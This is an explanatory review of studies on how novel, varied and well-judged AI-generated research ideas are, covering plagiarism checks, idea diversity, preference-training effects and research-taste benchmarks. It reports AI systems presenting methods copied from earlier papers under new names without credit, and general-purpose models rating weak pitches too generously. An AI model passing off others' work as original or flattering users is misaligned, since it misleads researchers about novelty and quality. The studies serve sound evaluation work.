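A reviewer can rate an idea as new simply because she hasn't read the paper that already contains it. In the first study, reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of the 298 reviews to argue that an idea was not new, but nobody had asked them to search for copying.

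Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 documents that AI systems had written. Thirty-six were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the program in the 2024 study, four were examples that the 2024 study had published, and ten were papers from another system, The AI Scientist. The experts assumed that each document contained plagiarism and looked for the source. They scored overlap with earlier work from 1, for a completely original idea, to 5, for a method that matched one or two papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit.

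When an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed the score for 24 per cent of the 50 documents. The figure is 36 per cent if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

Two of the four published examples from the 2024 study were among the confirmed cases. One proposed a way to measure how uncertain a model is about its answers. Its method matched the one in an existing paper part by part, but with different names, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

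Software didn't reliably find such overlaps. To test it, the researchers had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 existing papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognised about 89 per cent of the copies when they also had the original paper, but only 51 and 69 per cent, respectively, when they had to find it through an academic search engine. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies it was given.

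The experts had been told to presume copying, which may have made them too ready to see it. In four cases, researchers who had written the earlier paper lowered the score by at least two points, and the confirmed figures include those corrections. All 50 documents came from AI systems, which is a more serious limit. Researchers also reinvent existing methods, and without human proposals for comparison, nobody can tell whether 24 per cent is unusually high. Overlap also doesn't prove that the model copied a paper, since it could have reached the same method independently. Either way, the idea isn't new, so the novelty ratings in the 2024 study were probably too high for some of the model's ideas.

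### Can a model reach an idea before reading about it?

One way to rule out copying is to test a model on ideas that appeared after its training. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured how much help a model needs to reach such an idea. Their method resembles the game Twenty Questions:

1. The model under test asks a multiple-choice question about the unknown idea and gives each possible answer a probability.
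2. A second model, the guide, knows the idea. It picks an answer and can't pass on anything else.
3. The tested model pays a cost that depends on the probability p it gave that answer. The cost is −log₂ p, measured in bits.
4. The questions continue until the tested model submits an idea. A third model judges whether it matches the original.

An answer that the tested model gave a probability of 50 per cent adds 1 bit to the total, and one that it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. A low total means that the model was already likely to go in the right direction.

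The researchers illustrate this with ResNet, a well-known neural network design. The first question is about the field, and the model gives computer vision a probability of 0.30. The guide picks computer vision, which adds 1.74 bits to the total. After two more answers, the total is 7.38 bits. The model then submits the central idea of ResNet, and the judge accepts it.

The total also says something about what the model could do without help. Suppose it answered its own questions at random, using the probabilities it had assigned. Its chance of choosing the same answers would be the product of those probabilities, which is 2 to the power of minus the total cost. For 7.38 bits that is about one in 167. The true chance of reaching the idea is at least this high, because other answers might lead to it too. (The full method adds costs for going back to an earlier question and for ideas that the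 judge accepts only some of the time.)

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 deep-learning papers published between May and September 2026. Each paper had topped Hugging Face's daily list of popular papers, and the researchers screened out any that a model could recall from the title. To pass the stricter of two tests, a submitted idea had to include the main object of the research and how it worked.

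| Model | Bits needed to reach half the papers | Bits needed to reach 80% of the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 104.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 141.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 111.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 | Did not reach 80% |

The first three models needed almost the same amount of help with the easier half of the papers, but Opus 5 needed much more with the harder ones. Combining the three reduced the help needed for half the papers to 55.8 bits, so the models differed in which ideas they were good at reaching. For comparison, the file-compression program gzip needed a median of 5,712 bits to store a summary of one idea, although it had to preserve every word.

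A model that needs 69.9 bits to reach an idea is guaranteed only about a one in 10²¹ chance of reaching it without help. But this is the chance of producing one particular idea out of a vast number, and a good researcher would also be very unlikely to think of the exact contents of a given paper from next summer. The main results compare models with one another, so they don't show whether an expert would need more bits or fewer. To measure that gap, researchers would have to play the same game and state their own probabilities.

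Opus 5 used an average of 72 bits of guidance on each of the 74 papers whose ideas it reached. About 44 of those bits went on keywords, often for concepts that were not among its first guesses. About 15 went on identifying the field and the type of contribution, which any player would have to learn. In one example, an earlier model, Fable 5, worked out from 48 bits of guidance that the paper proposed a shared library of skills for AI agents. It needed another 16 bits to add the missing principle, a scheme for organising the skills and the relations between them, and pass the stricter test.

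Further training can make a large difference. On a separate set of 40 papers and with the more lenient test, GLM 5.2 needed 100.6 bits to reach half the ideas and GLM 5.3 needed 53.4, although both started from the same basic training. More reasoning helped less reliably. Setting Opus 5 to its maximum effort raised the median number of bits it needed from 45.0 to 54.6, but it reached all 40 ideas instead of 39.

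Models carried out almost every part of this test. Opus 5 summarised the papers, Fable 5 was the guide and GPT-5.5 was the judge, so a vague submission could sometimes have passed. The researchers noticed some vague wording but no more serious attempts to fool the judge. The target papers were popular, but not proven to be important. The guide also steers the model towards an idea that people have already chosen to pursue, so needing little guidance doesn't show that the model could pick that idea out from the many others it might propose.

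## Do models produce a narrower range of ideas than people?

In most comparisons, a language model's ideas are more alike than those of a group of people. Part of this gap comes from how researchers measure similarity, and different instructions can reduce it. Variety matters because the best idea tends to be better when the ideas differ more. A researcher who collects a hundred ideas may carry out only one or two, so the best ideas matter more than the average one.

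### Why does variety affect the best idea?

If the quality scores of ideas followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 independent ideas would average about 2.5, a score that only about one idea in 160 reaches.

Now suppose that the 100 ideas are variations on a theme, so that the scores of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Each score then has two parts:

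score = √0.5 × shared part + √0.5 × individual part

Both parts follow the original curve, but the shared part is the same for all 100 ideas. A poor theme makes every idea worse, and choosing the best one can't undo that. Choosing improves only the individual part, so the best idea averages √0.5 × 2.5, or about 1.8, which is about the same as the best of 16 independent ideas.

| Number of ideas | Average score of the best, if independent | Average score of the best, if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
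|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

A model can make up for this by producing more ideas. With about 3,000 correlated ideas, its best would match the best of 100 independent ones, and with 10,000 its best would be better, averaging 2.7. Models write ideas cheaply, so this is realistic if somebody can find the best one. The model could also match 100 independent human ideas with 100 of its own if its ideas were about 0.7 standard deviations better on average.

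The calculation depends on how closely the value of one idea predicts the value of another, which none of the studies below measured. They measured how alike ideas are in wording, topic or type. Two similar proposals can differ in value because only one has a fatal flaw, and two unrelated proposals can both be mediocre. Near-copies, however, add almost nothing, and they made up most of the model's short ideas in the 2024 study of research proposals. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a method of making models' answers more varied, gives the same reason for concern, which is that repeated attempts return to the same approaches and make rarer but stronger answers harder to find.

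### How do models' research ideas differ from published ones?

The largest comparison of research ideas used 11,683 published papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took about half from three machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, which covers subjects such as physics, chemistry and biology. They compared the idea in each paper with ideas that models proposed from the same earlier literature:

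1. A language model summarised each paper's idea as a motivation (why the work was needed) and a method (what the researchers did).
2. It worked backwards to find four to eight earlier papers that had probably shaped the idea.
3. Nine language models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea in the same format.
4. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas into seven types of motivation and seven types of method.

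The types come from a classification that Chen and colleagues based on the advice that American research funders give applicants. The columns below are separate lists, so any motivation can go with any method.

| Why the study is needed | What the study does |
|---|---|
| Evidence conflicts, or something fails unexpectedly | Combines separate lines of work |
| Nobody can explain why something happens | Extends earlier work to wider or more realistic conditions |
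| Earlier work makes narrow or unrealistic assumptions | Makes a method less likely to fail |
| The field lacks a measurement or test | Develops a theory, proof or definition |
| Separate literatures or methods need connecting | Measures or compares something systematically |
| Existing methods are unreliable or unsafe | Builds a tool, system or material |
| Cost, time or data limits progress | Searches for a better or cheaper solution |

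To compare people with a model, the researchers used the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all types, of |human share − model share|

For example, suppose there were only three types, and human ideas were split 40, 35 and 25 per cent while a model's were split 60, 30 and 10. The differences are 20, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40, and the distance is half of that, or 0.20. One in five of the model's ideas would have to change type to match the human split.

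The models' distance from people ranged from 0.348 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 0.521 (the open model GPT-OSS-120B) for motivations, and from 0.211 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 0.391 for methods. The need to connect separate literatures or methods motivated 12.1 per cent of human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of model ideas, depending on the model. Combining separate lines of work was the main method in 5.1 per cent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of model ideas.

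Those figures imply that connecting things was almost the only motivation the models overused. GPT-OSS-120B used it 52 percentage points more often than people did, which accounts for its entire distance of 0.521. Overuse of this motivation also accounts for nearly all of the distance for the other models whose figures Chen and colleagues break down.

When GPT-5.4-mini reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34 per cent of ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 2 per cent of human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb in less than 1 per cent of the models' ideas and 9 per cent of human ideas. People more often proposed replacing one faulty part of an existing method with something better.

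Giving the models more information or more reasoning did not widen their range of ideas. In a smaller test, the same two models connected literatures even more often when they had summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. With extended reasoning turned on, the share rose from 50 to 71 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### How much of that gap comes from the comparison itself?

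Published papers are a filtered sample. A researcher may think of many ways to combine two methods but reject most of them, and a journal may reject another. People's first ideas might therefore include far more than 12 per cent of this type. The models' ideas were not filtered, so a fair test would ask researchers for new ideas based on the same earlier papers.

The instructions probably also added to the difference. The models had to be "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and to write a motivation that "should synthesize the research gap", whereas the summaries of human papers focused on how each one differed from earlier work. When Chen and colleagues tried more neutral instructions, the share of ideas about connecting literatures fell from 50 to 45 per cent for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52 to 55 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the wording alone can't explain the gap. Even with the neutral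 instructions, the model had to produce a single idea from several papers, which encourages it to connect them.

A smaller concern is that a model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled the ideas. Its labels agreed closely with the judgement of two of the researchers, with scores of 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researchers saw each label before deciding whether it was acceptable, which makes agreement more likely. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the nine models tested, but its labels placed its own ideas among the furthest from people's, so they don't seem biased in its favour.

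The gap between people and models also varied by field. In machine learning, connecting literatures motivated 14 per cent of human ideas and 59 to 82 per cent of the models' ideas, compared with 10 per cent and 24 to 54 per cent in the *Nature Communications* papers.

The human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each model produced all 11,683 of its ideas alone. A single chemist asked for that many ideas would probably repeat herself too. The study is therefore more relevant to what would happen if a whole field got its ideas from the same model. It doesn't show that a model has a narrower range of ideas than one researcher.

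A narrow range also doesn't make any one idea bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for identifying a specific problem and avoiding generic language. Combination is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, and some valuable research consists of connecting two fields. But a field that relied on such ideas would have fewer proposals to question an assumption or build a new instrument.

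### Do different models have the same ideas?

A field could get a wider range of ideas by using several models instead of one, but only if the models differ. For the same research papers, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were more similar to each other than to the human idea.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a similar pattern in everyday requests. They gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies to each prompt from each model. They measured similarity with the cosine described earlier, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's replies to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same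 motto for a self-help page, word for word.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's replies would be. Randomly paired replies to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible replies to the same prompt would score higher because they share a subject and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Replies in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than replies with different ideas.

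Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the metaphors. They found a river in 90 per cent of the original replies that they could examine, and in 80 per cent of new replies from 15 more recent models. Perhaps most people would also compare time to a river if asked, since the comparison has been made since antiquity. The researchers tried to check this by collecting people's replies online, but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of what they received.

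Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, supply a human baseline for three other tasks: very short stories, slogans for a smartphone, and unusual uses for everyday objects. They calculated

diversity ratio = (1 − average similarity of the model's answers) ÷ (1 − average similarity of people's answers)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as those of the same number of people. All three models scored below 1 on every task. GPT-5.4's slogans had the lowest ratio, 0.18, so two of its slogans were on average less than a fifth as far apart as two written by different people.

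The gap depended heavily on what the researchers compared:

| | Stories, full text | Stories, plot summary | Object uses, grouped by idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The models did better when the comparison covered only plots and not prose style. For object uses, Claude's ratio was 0.31 based on the full wording of each answer, but 0.72 based only on whether two answers proposed the same use. A good part of the measured similarity is therefore in how ideas are expressed, which matters more to a novelist than to an engineer looking for a mechanism.

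Models may also differ from one another more on technical problems than on slogans. In the guessing test on new deep-learning papers, for example, different leading models were good at reaching different ideas.

### What happens when many people use the same model?

Most people who use a model for ideas also contribute their own, but in an early experiment with GPT-4 this restored only part of the variety. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

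Stories by writers who could request five ideas from GPT-4 scored 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. But the stories written with GPT-4's help were more alike. Access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to its group's average on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written alone.

GPT-4 mainly helped writers who had scored poorly on the test of naming ten unrelated words. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without it. The model therefore seems to have improved the weaker stories more than the strongest ones. A publisher who wanted only the best story would have gained little from a higher average.

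*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a public contest in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions than people working with AI, but the AI-assisted solutions scored higher for feasibility and value.

### Why might preference training narrow a model's answers?

Preference training can reduce variety even when raters aren't looking for similar answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, a preference for text that feels familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that this preference persists when answers are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

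As with sycophancy, a slight bias among raters can have a large effect. In its standard form, the training aims for

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where the score reflects what raters like and β controls how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters favour familiar answers, the score includes a bonus of α × ln(old probability), where α is the strength of the bias. The formula then becomes

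new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α ÷ β)

Suppose that a model compares time to a river in 50 per cent of its replies, to a thief in 30 per cent and to a glacier in 20 per cent, and that raters would otherwise like all three equally. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the training cubes each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The model can still produce the glacier metaphor afterwards, but it does so in only 5 per cent of replies, compared with 78 per cent for the river and 17 per cent for the thief.

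Experiments support part of this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that found that training on example answers preserved variety, while a common form of preference training reduced it. After the full training process, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test. But the test used factual questions, for which it is good to give the same correct answer every time.

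Other parts of training can also cause repetition. The same paper describes how researchers traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Less biased raters would not have prevented such repetition, because it came from the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can also be more varied than the people they are meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data. Nobody has yet shown which stage of training makes models propose so many ways of connecting literatures.

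### Can prompting or sampling restore variety?

If a model has merely become less likely to give unusual answers, a user may still be able to get them. The simplest method is to raise the temperature setting, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Azad and Baten found that the highest temperature they tried gave more variety than the lowest for every model and task. But very high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with min-p sampling, which excludes words much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 61 per cent of pairs of replies had a similarity above 0.8.

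Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. Azad and Baten had the models answer as 32 characters with different personalities, and variety increased in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The diversity ratio of GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93, almost the level of the human group. This shows that a narrow range is not a fixed property of the model, but Azad and Baten did not report whether the slogans were as good.

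Schaeffer and colleagues tested smaller changes, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The wording of the replies became much more varied, and among the replies the researchers could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The effective number of different ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance.

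Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did. The gain may come from asking for several answers at once rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about the same as simply asking for many answers at once, or slightly worse. When a model gives its answers together, it can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, which it can't do if it starts afresh each time.

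Developers can also change how they train models. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the training data, give extra weight to unusual ones, or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Users would then not need to write special prompts. But somebody has to decide which unusual answers are good, which is much harder for a research idea than for a joke.

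## Can models tell which ideas are worth pursuing?

General-purpose models are poor at predicting which research proposals experienced researchers will prefer. Models trained on past decisions or results do much better, sometimes better than experts. One recent model also designed experiments more efficiently than experts did, once someone else had chosen the problem. There is less evidence on how well models choose problems, and it is less favourable to them.

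Research taste is skill in judging which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. An adviser needs a similar skill to tell a restaurant owner which of her five plans to drop. The skill matters more as ideas become easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, employees who work with highly capable models come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. In the 2024 study of research proposals, the model's ideas scored higher when a researcher picked them than when the model's own program did, so the program had passed over better ideas than some of those it picked.

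### How much does a poor judge lose?

The earlier calculation, in which the best of 100 independent ideas averaged 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, assumed a judge who always finds it. Suppose that a judge gives each idea a score, that scores and true quality both follow the standard bell curve, and that they have a correlation of r. Then

expected quality of an idea = r × the judge's score

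The highest of 100 scores averages 2.5, so the idea that receives it has an average quality of r × 2.5. A judge with an r of 0.5 gets 1.25, or half the possible gain. The rule also applies to ideas that share a theme, as long as r is the correlation within that set. This rule explains why top-rated ideas tend to disappoint, since their quality is on average lower than their score.

Most tests report how often a judge picks the better of two ideas. For bell curves, that is related to r by

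chance of picking the better of two random ideas = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Picks the better of two | r | Average quality of the idea chosen from 100 | A perfect judge would do about as well with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 idea |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.8 | 3 ideas |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.5 | 9 ideas |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.9 | 20 ideas |
| 100% | 1 | 2.5 | 100 ideas |

Generating more ideas does little to make up for poor judgement. A judge who picks the better of two ideas 60 per cent of the time would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean when choosing from a million ideas, which is less than the 77 per cent judge gets from a hundred. These figures are only a rough guide, because the quality of real ideas doesn't follow a bell curve exactly.

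### How well do models predict which proposals researchers prefer?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They carried out the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic and built the test in five steps:

1. They started with 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted them. After adding some questions and discarding others, they had 45.
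2. A program based on Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question and narrowed them down to three, which made 135 in total.
3. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

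Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety took part. Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent for strong-confidence judgements. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement at 77 per cent for the final 92 pairs of proposals.

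The recorded discussions show why agreement was so low at first. In 23 per cent of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work. In 21 per cent, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In another 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 per cent of pairs, 10 points above chance. Human agreement is 27 points above chance, so the model covered about 37 per cent of the gap between chance and human agreement. With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about three-quarters.

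Luck may also have helped the winner, Fable 5. The 19 models averaged 52 per cent. If they had all guessed independently at random, the highest score would still have averaged about 60 per cent. Fable 5 probably has some skill, though, because its score rose from 48 per cent at low reasoning effort to 60 per cent at maximum effort. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

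Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and Fable 5's overall score implies that it got only about 4 of them right. Models gave too much weight to how well each proposal in these pairs answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, models did 17 points better on these pairs. Part of the gap therefore comes from models' habit of sticking closely to the user's question, which is usually a strength.

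The human agreement rate also depends on which pairs are chosen. Other ways of limiting repeated proposals gave rates from 70 to 82 per cent. Removing the four most frequent proposals left 52 pairs, on which human agreement was about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scored 62 per cent. That score is about 60 per cent of the way from chance to human agreement.

Two features of the design probably made the test harder for models. The researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final scores, but the models did not. Opus 4.6 had also helped discard weaker proposals before any person saw them, so the remaining ones probably differed mostly in ways that models find hard to judge. On the other hand, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and might have agreed more if they had spent longer.

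### Can a test labelled by experts reveal better judgement than theirs?

In a test like this one, a model loses a point whenever it disagrees with the expert, even if the model is right. Suppose two researchers each identify the better proposal 87 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would agree on about 77 per cent of pairs, including about 2 per cent where both are wrong. A model with perfect judgement would score 87 per cent against either researcher's choices, while a model that copied one researcher's choices, including the mistakes, would score 100 per cent against that researcher.

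On those assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60 per cent is too low to suggest superior judgement. But researchers who trained in the same programmes may make the same mistakes, such as overrating a fashionable method. They would then agree on wrong answers, and a model without that bias would score worse. A test needs another standard, such as the results of the research, to show who is right.

### Can a model choose a better next step than a researcher?

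Anthropic examined sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It identified 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

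The judge preferred the step from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64 per cent.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and in those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

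The two results allow a rough estimate of when a model would win a fair comparison. Suppose every decision in a session was either a detour or a strong step, and a model won 64 per cent of the detours and 20 per cent of the strong steps. It would win more than half of all decisions only if detours made up over two-thirds of them, which seems unlikely for skilled researchers. Real sessions also contain many decisions that are neither.

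The test is more useful for comparing models with one another, since they were all tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude's judgement improved within half a year, although Anthropic was testing its own models and used another of them as the judge. Anthropic thinks that, for now, people have better research taste, including in choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

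### Can a model learn a field's standards from its journals?

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions as the standard for judging ideas. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers by prestige and took 30 recent articles from each tier. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Models and people guessed each article's tier from its pitch, and random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

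| Who judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning | 59.2% |

The majority vote covers only the 89 pitches without a tie. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task, in this case 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, but it beat the editors and the leading models. Fine-tuning also worked in seven other social sciences. The accuracy of the best fine-tuned model in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

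The general-purpose models rated the pitches too generously. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier. This would be a serious fault in an adviser, because a doctoral student who asked such a model whether to abandon a weak project would seldom get a clear yes.

The same kinds of model did much better when they compared two pitches. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast picked the one from the higher tier in 74 to 79 per cent of 300 pairs, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so in 84 per cent. General-purpose models can therefore often identify the stronger of two pitches, even though they are poor at rating each one separately. A user choosing between two projects is probably better off asking a model to compare them than to rate each one.

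People had a similar difficulty. The editors and board members agreed moderately about the order of the pitches but hardly at all about the exact tier, where their agreement score was 0.047 and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 earlier studies that put agreement between journal reviewers at 0.17 on the same kind of scale. Because individual opinions are so noisy, a model trained on thousands of past decisions can learn a pattern that one editor or a small panel may miss.

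The comparison favoured the fine-tuned models, which had been trained on thousands of labelled pitches in the same format, while the editors had no such practice. Journal prestige is also an imperfect measure of an idea's worth, because editors consider a paper's methods and results too. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on editors' decisions may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant theories. For example, a model trained on medical journals from the 1840s might well have rejected Semmelweis's advice to wash hands.

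### Can models predict which idea will work?

Experimental results are a better standard than opinion or prestige for judging whether a method works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. The task was to read descriptions of both methods and predict which had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than the training data of GPT-4.1, the main model they used.

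The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searched older papers. This system was right 77 per cent of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 scored around 50 per cent even with the search tool. An answer counted as correct only if the model named the same winner when the researchers swapped the order of the two methods. Random guessing would therefore have scored 25 per cent, so the general-purpose models may have had a little more skill than their scores suggest.

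The researchers also recruited 25 experts to predict the results of 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64.4 per cent). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the human total to 27, but this favours the humans, because nobody could have known in advance who those experts would be. In this sample, the system beat the majority vote by seven pairs and the best individuals by only two.

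Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time. That figure overstates their consensus, because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69 per cent of the time, so the experts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

The researchers ran a harder test on unpublished projects from the study in which people spent months carrying out human and model ideas. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas in addition to published ones.

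Later work also suggests that experience of past results matters more than general ability. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 AI experiments and found that giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. If the earlier calculation applied exactly, that rise would improve the idea chosen from 100 by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. In the study, using this knowledge to choose experiments over several rounds raised the best improvement found by 15.8 per cent.

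Citations are another possible standard, but they accumulate slowly and depend partly on the fame of the authors and the journal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting which of 38 papers on reinforcement learning would gain citations fastest, and giving them longer summaries helped little. This is weaker evidence than a failure to predict experimental results, because the sample is small and comes from one narrow field, and because a paper can be valuable without being popular.

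### Can models design experiments better than experts?

Researchers usually keep judging their ideas as they run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this part of research taste with eight new problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a model on.

They separated judgement from programming skill. The model or person under test only described experiments and interpreted their results, while the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The researchers then calculated

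compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score ÷ time the model needed for the same score

If an expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the multiplier would be 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the best of a small group of experts, though not necessarily the best in the field. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

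The experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than chance. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to check its result. A model that doesn't check can waste computing time building on an improvement that was only luck.

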